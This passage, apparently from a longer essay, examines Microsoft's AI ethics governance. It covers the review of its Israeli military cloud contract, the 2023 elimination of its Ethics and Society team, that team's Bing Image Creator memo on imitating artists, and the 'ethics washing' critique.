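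Covington's review covered Microsoft's own business records, such as financial statements, internal documents and messages. It did not examine the ministry's files, because Microsoft does not access customers' content in investigations of this kind. That rule is reasonable and benefits other customers too, but it meant that Microsoft switched off services without being able to establish what the recordings contained or what the military did with them. Smith thanked the Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft "could not access". Microsoft had also said in May that it cannot see how customers use software on their own servers, or what the ministry does on other companies' clouds.

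In *The Role of Private Actors in Military AI Governance*, Ganeeva (2026) studied Microsoft's work for Israel and concluded that the company has extensive AI rules but little influence over how a powerful state uses its products. Ganeeva, who worked for Microsoft until 2021, relied on public documents and press reports. According to one of those reports, Microsoft provided the ministry with 19,000 hours of engineering support between October 2023 and June 2024. If that figure is right, Microsoft had more ways to learn about the ministry's projects than its remarks about visibility suggest, even without opening the ministry's files.

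Her evidence stops in May 2025. The cut-off four months later weakens her conclusion, because Microsoft restricted what a state client could do with its services. It doesn't refute her conclusion, since Microsoft noted press reports that the ministry planned to move the data to a competitor's cloud. She also goes too far in saying that Microsoft admitted granting Israel an exception to its terms of use after October 7, 2023. Microsoft said it had given emergency help "beyond the terms of our commercial agreements" to rescue hostages, and had refused some requests. This may mean only that it provided extra services, not that it gave Israel permission to break the rules.

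The inquiry ended with Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, which The National's *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance after review* (2026) reported on June 5, 2026. Microsoft listed five measures:

- a stronger review of national security work before it signs a contract;
- a review of how it oversees employees' security clearances in some countries outside the United States;
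- periodic reviews of its policies on acceptable use and national security, and of how it applies them;
- more guidance for employees on those policies;
- a new channel, open to anonymous reports, for concerns about how Microsoft develops or deploys technology.

The first measure matters most here because it would require ethical review before a sale. Neither the AnyVision deal nor, as far as anyone can tell, the Army contract was reviewed effectively at that stage. Microsoft has not said who will carry out this review or whether they can stop a contract. The new channel gives employees a clearer way to object, but another group inside Microsoft decides how to handle their objections.

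The summary reports few findings. It repeats what Smith had announced in September and adds that Covington's later work did not change the facts. It does not specify which other elements of the Guardian's story the evidence supported, and it does not include Covington's report or list of suggestions. Its title refers to an "external investigation", but the text describes an "attorney-directed internal investigation" for which Microsoft retained Covington. In December 2025, shareholders had already rejected a proposal that Microsoft assess how well its human rights checks worked. KIRO 7's *One year after protest, organizers say Microsoft still needs to cut ties* (2026) reports that the organizers of the Redmond encampment were still demanding in August 2026 that Microsoft end its ties with the Israeli military.

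Microsoft's summary does not mention Aether, the Office of Responsible AI or the Sensitive Uses review, even though the services Microsoft disabled included AI services. Microsoft put its human rights team in charge of reconsidering when a project needs extra checks and of setting "clearer escalation pathways across subject matter expert teams". Those teams could include Aether's experts, but Microsoft does not name the teams.

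## The 2023 layoff of the Ethics and Society team and the charge of ethics washing

The disputes over the Army headset and AnyVision were about whom Microsoft did business with. Ethical objections can also change a product during design, and raising them at that stage was largely the job of Microsoft's Ethics and Society team. The team was separate from Aether, which advised executives on policy and difficult cases. Ethics and Society helped designers and engineers work out what the company's AI principles meant for their products.

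Designers needed the help because principles such as fairness and transparency are too general to determine what an image generator should do when a user types in the name of a living painter. A former member quoted in Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* recalled that people would read the principles from the Office of Responsible AI and say, "I don't know how this applies." The former member said the team's job was to show them how, and to write rules where none existed. The team also created Judgment Call, a role-playing game in which designers imagined the harms an AI product might cause and discussed them during development.

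### From 30 people to none

The team was largest in 2020, when it had roughly 30 members, including engineers, designers and philosophers. A reorganization in October 2022 cut it to about seven, with most of the others moving to different jobs at Microsoft. On March 6, 2023, the company told the remaining members in a video meeting that it was eliminating the team, as part of layoffs that affected 10,000 employees.

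Platformer obtained a recording of the meeting that followed the October reorganization, in which John Montgomery, a corporate vice president for AI, explained why much of the team was moving. He said there was "very very high" pressure from Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, and Satya Nadella, the chief executive, to get OpenAI's newest models to customers "at a very high speed". One employee asked him to reconsider, saying that the team had always worried about Microsoft's negative effects on society, which were significant. "Can I reconsider? I don't think I will," Montgomery answered, because "the pressures remain the same". He also said the team was not going away but "evolving", with more of its work moving into the product teams. Microsoft closed the team about five months later.

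This evidence is unusually direct because a senior executive was explaining a decision to the people it affected. Most of what outsiders know about ethical review at Microsoft comes from the company's own publications. However, he was describing pressure from other people, and his remarks were about the reorganization, not the later layoff. He did not say that anyone had told him to skip ethical checks.

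Scott's part in this is awkward for Microsoft because he also co-chairs the Responsible AI Council, the executive body on which Aether sits. With both jobs, he is well placed to slow down a product he thinks is unsafe. But he also has to decide what to do when the two jobs conflict, and in October 2022 he seems to have put speed first. Microsoft had a lot of money at stake, and when it relaunched Bing with AI in February 2023, it told investors that each percentage point of the search market it took from Google would bring in $2 billion a year.

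### The Bing Image Creator memo

In 2022 the team studied Bing Image Creator, which used OpenAI's DALL-E system to generate images from text. Testing showed that a prompt with only an artist's name and a medium, such as painting or photography, produced images "almost impossible to differentiate from the original works". The team warned in a memo that this could harm artists and the people with a financial stake in their work. It also objected to OpenAI's new terms of service, which gave users full ownership of the images they generated. The team wrote that if the system replicated existing work, it was "ethically suspect" to suggest that whoever typed the prompt owned the result.

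The memo based much of its case on the risk to Microsoft's brand. It described the risk of complaints from artists and bad publicity as "real and significant enough to require redress". This was a sensible approach for a team that could not stop a launch and had to persuade people who could. But it only works while executives worry more about bad publicity than about launching late.

Two of the team's proposed remedies are public. Microsoft could block users from naming living artists in prompts, or create a marketplace that offered an artist's work for sale when someone searched for the artist's name. The block looks easier, although users could have evaded it by describing an artist's style. The marketplace might have earned artists some money, but Microsoft would have had to build a new business and get artists to join it. Neither remedy addressed another complaint in the memo, that few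 artists had probably consented to the use of their work as training data. Getty Images made a similar complaint in February 2023, when it sued Stability AI, the maker of a rival image generator, over more than 12 million pictures.

Employees told Platformer that Microsoft adopted neither remedy and launched the tool in a few test countries in October 2022. Microsoft replied that it had modified the tool before launch to address the concerns in the memo, and that the memo had prompted more work by its responsible AI team. These accounts can both be true, since Microsoft may have made other changes, but it did not say what they were, so outsiders can't tell whether the memo led to any protection for artists. The team shrank in the same month as the launch, but nothing in the reporting suggests that Microsoft was punishing the team for the memo.

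Microsoft's later statements about the product answer only part of the concern. In May 2023 Microsoft announced that it would label images from Bing Image Creator with signed information about their origin. That can help a buyer distinguish a generated picture from an artist's own work, but it doesn't prevent the imitation. Microsoft's 2026 transparency report includes a case study of MAI-Image-1 and MAI-Image-2, two in-house image models that the company has used in Bing Image Creator. It lists explicit violence, nudity and child safety as the key risks, but not imitation of living artists, although Microsoft may handle that elsewhere.

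The memo is evidence about the Ethics and Society team, and neither the employees nor Microsoft mentioned Aether in connection with it. Microsoft does list Aether among the groups that worked on the larger launch that followed, the February 2023 release of the new Bing, a search engine with a built-in chatbot. Microsoft staff had begun probing GPT-4, the model behind the chatbot, in late summer 2022, and the company first released the product as a limited preview. Microsoft learned only during the preview that very long conversations could produce repetitive or inconsistent answers, and it then capped their length. Meyer (2023), in *Microsoft’s A.I. ethics layoffs send a worrying signal*, wrote that the safeguards had not stopped the chatbot from "behaving like a toxic creep".

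So the launch still included ethical review despite the pressure for speed, and reviewers had several months with the model. In its account, Microsoft does not say whether any of them could have delayed the release.

### Microsoft's reply and the staffing figures

Natasha Crampton, who leads the Office of Responsible AI, gave the fullest reply in Microsoft's *Reflecting on our responsible AI program* (2023). She wrote that in 2022 the company had invested in the team responsible for its Azure OpenAI Service and had moved Ethics and Society members into user research and design teams. It had then made the "hard decision" to wind down the rest of the team, which affected seven people. Aether and her Office remained. She wrote that Microsoft had learned that no single team or discipline could do responsible AI work for the whole company.

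Crampton's and Montgomery's explanations are compatible. Both described a move into product teams, which Crampton presented as a lesson about what works and Montgomery presented as a consequence of the hurry.

There is a good case for the move. A specialist inside a product team hears about plans early and can change a design before anyone is attached to it, while a central team may arrive too late. But the specialist may then report to a manager whose main goal is to ship the product. Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology at the Hertie School in Berlin, told Meyer that Microsoft had seemed sincere when she visited several years earlier, but that its ethics work was "probably not long-term stable" without the extra central team.

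On the whole, her prediction has not come true. The Office of Responsible AI is a central team, and the program around it has grown. Microsoft counts nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features between July 2025 and June 2026, in addition to the Sensitive Uses cases. By its account, work on Copilot Health, a service that answers medical questions, also included the kind of design work the closed team used to do. Reviewers worried that users would leave out important details, such as a recent long flight when asking about calf pain, so the product team made the software ask follow-up questions.

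But that change probably made Copilot Health a better product, so nobody had to give up much for it. Blocking artists' names would have removed something users wanted. The employees were afraid about cases like the artists', in which a specialist has to defend people who are not customers.

Some of the team's approach survives. Steph Ballard, Microsoft's director of responsible AI practice, trained in value-sensitive design, which considers human values from the start of a project, according to the University of Washington Information School's *Alum leads Microsoft's efforts to 'get it right' on AI safety* (2026). Her job includes helping to set baseline requirements for the teams that build AI. Requirements reach more products than a small design team could, but they don't replace the team's work of helping people who had read the rules and still didn't know how to apply them.

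Microsoft also replied with staffing figures. In May 2023 it had nearly 350 people working on responsible AI, 129 of them full time. For the rest it was a core part of a wider job. The latest comparable total is from Microsoft's 2024 transparency report, in which the company said the group had grown to more than 400 during the second half of 2023. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Boosts Responsible AI Team From 350 to 400 Personnel* (2024) reported that more than half of them worked on it full time and that the additional members included existing employees as well as new hires.

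The full-time figure is more impressive. It rose from 129 to more than 200, a bigger increase than in the group as a whole, so Microsoft did more than relabel people with a passing interest in the subject. *Who's Actually Working on Safe AI at Microsoft?* (2024), by the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, concluded that no more than 4% of Microsoft's AI workforce was working on responsibility. It assumed that the 400 people were equivalent to about 300 full-time posts and compared that with an outside estimate of 7,133 AI employees. The percentage is rough because some of the 400 work in policy or sales and may not be among the 7,133.

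Both sides cite headcount, which measures how much work a company can do on tests, guidance and training. That work matters, but headcount doesn't show whether anyone can hold up a launch. Montgomery turned down a request from a team that had just lost most of its members, but he could have given the same answer to a team of 300. A team of five would have had a stronger position than either if a product had needed its written approval. The closing of Ethics and Society is therefore weak evidence about the authority of the groups that remained.

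### What ethics washing means

"Ethics washing" is modeled on "greenwashing", the use of environmental claims to make a company look cleaner than it is. The literature also describes a political motive for ethics washing. In *Ethics as an Escape from Regulation* (2018), Ben Wagner argued that companies and governments often turn to ethics as a softer alternative to law. He proposed criteria for recognizing serious ethical commitments, including outside participation, independent oversight and openness about why a body reached its decisions.

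Rodrigo Ochigame, who had worked in an AI ethics group at the MIT Media Lab, made a harsher accusation in *The Invention of "Ethical AI"* (2019), an article for The Intercept. Ochigame argued that technology companies promoted the whole field of AI ethics to avoid legally enforceable limits. Elettra Bietti, in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (2020), accepted that companies misuse ethics this way but warned against dismissing moral reasoning because companies exploit it. The Bing memo is a good example of the reasoning she wanted to protect, since the Microsoft employees who wrote it identified a real problem before the public did.

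Most of this criticism is about the industry, so treating it as evidence about Aether would be unfair. Ochigame names Microsoft, but for its lobbying on facial recognition. The critics who name Aether are mainly the employees who protested in 2018 and 2019, who complained that it was opaque and too weak to stop weapons work. Writing about the 2023 layoff, neither Platformer nor Meyer used the term "ethics washing". Meyer came closest when he wrote that it was easy to see the layoff as "the removal of bothersome friction".

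If Meyer is right, the layoff doesn't fit the charge of ethics washing well. A company that keeps ethicists for show has good reason to keep them, especially when there are only seven and it is about to attract attention for a risky product. Closing the team brought Microsoft bad press and saved it very little. The closure suggests that the team had become an inconvenience or a low priority, which supports a criticism of weakness rather than pretense. A critic could answer that the Office and Aether already gave Microsoft all the ethical credentials it needed, so it could do without the group closest to its products. That is possible but hard to test.

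### Testing the charge

The charge of ethics washing raises three questions that evidence could answer: whether the ethics body changes decisions even when doing so hurts the company, whether outsiders can verify this, and whether the company offers the body in place of regulation.

Microsoft can partly answer the charge that its ethics work costs it nothing. It has refused some sales of facial recognition, and after Sensitive Uses reviews it began to require customers to apply for access to its more sensitive AI services and state their intended use. That policy must lose it some business. The 2026 report describes smaller sacrifices. When testing MAI-Image-1, for example, Microsoft made its child-safety filters stricter, even though they would then block some harmless pictures. A body that existed only for show would not produce these results. But the known costs are modest, and there is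 no sign that ethical advice cost the company anything on the Army headset, the one very large contract among these disputes.

Microsoft does much worse on outside checks, at least on its decisions. The public learned about the Bing memo and Montgomery's explanation because employees talked and someone passed on a recording. Outsiders now test Microsoft's products more than they used to. Over the past year, Microsoft worked with ten firms on general AI risks and with eight firms and government institutes on dangers such as biological weapons. Several of its products also hold certificates under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. These arrangements can reveal a dangerous model or a badly run process, but not what Aether or the Office advised, or who overruled them. Revell (2026) reports in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* that the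 draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct of September 2026 is meant to guide model development from 2027. The code is likewise a published commitment about how models behave, not about which sales Microsoft will refuse.

Microsoft's strongest defense is its support for regulation. In its 2023 policy paper, Microsoft wrote that guardrails for AI "should not be left to technology companies alone". It called for a new government agency to license the most capable models, and for laws requiring "safety brakes" on AI that controls infrastructure such as the electrical grid. Such laws would bind Microsoft too. In 2020, the company ruled out sales of facial recognition to US police departments until a national law was in place, and it says its internal review helped convince it that new laws on the technology were necessary. If that is true, the review process that began under Aether gave Microsoft a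 reason to ask for regulation, which is nearly the reverse of what Wagner described.

Ochigame had anticipated part of this defense. In the 2019 article, Ochigame distinguished between no binding rules, moderate rules that require technical adjustments, and strict rules that curb or ban a technology, and argued that the industry could accept either of the first two. Ochigame cited Microsoft as an example because it had lobbied for milder legislation on facial recognition, notably in Washington State, while several cities were passing bans. Large companies may even prefer moderate rules, since they can afford compliance staff and smaller competitors may not be able to. The same suspicion applies to licenses for AI models.

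This is a reasonable objection to taking Microsoft's support for regulation as proof of good faith, but it changes the accusation. A company that asks for moderate laws, which are sometimes the right ones, is not using its ethics committee to escape law altogether, though it may still use the committee to argue that stricter laws are unnecessary. Microsoft can make that argument whenever it can cite its internal review as proof that a technology is safe to sell under the right conditions. The suspicion would be much weaker if Microsoft backed a ban on something it was selling at a profit.
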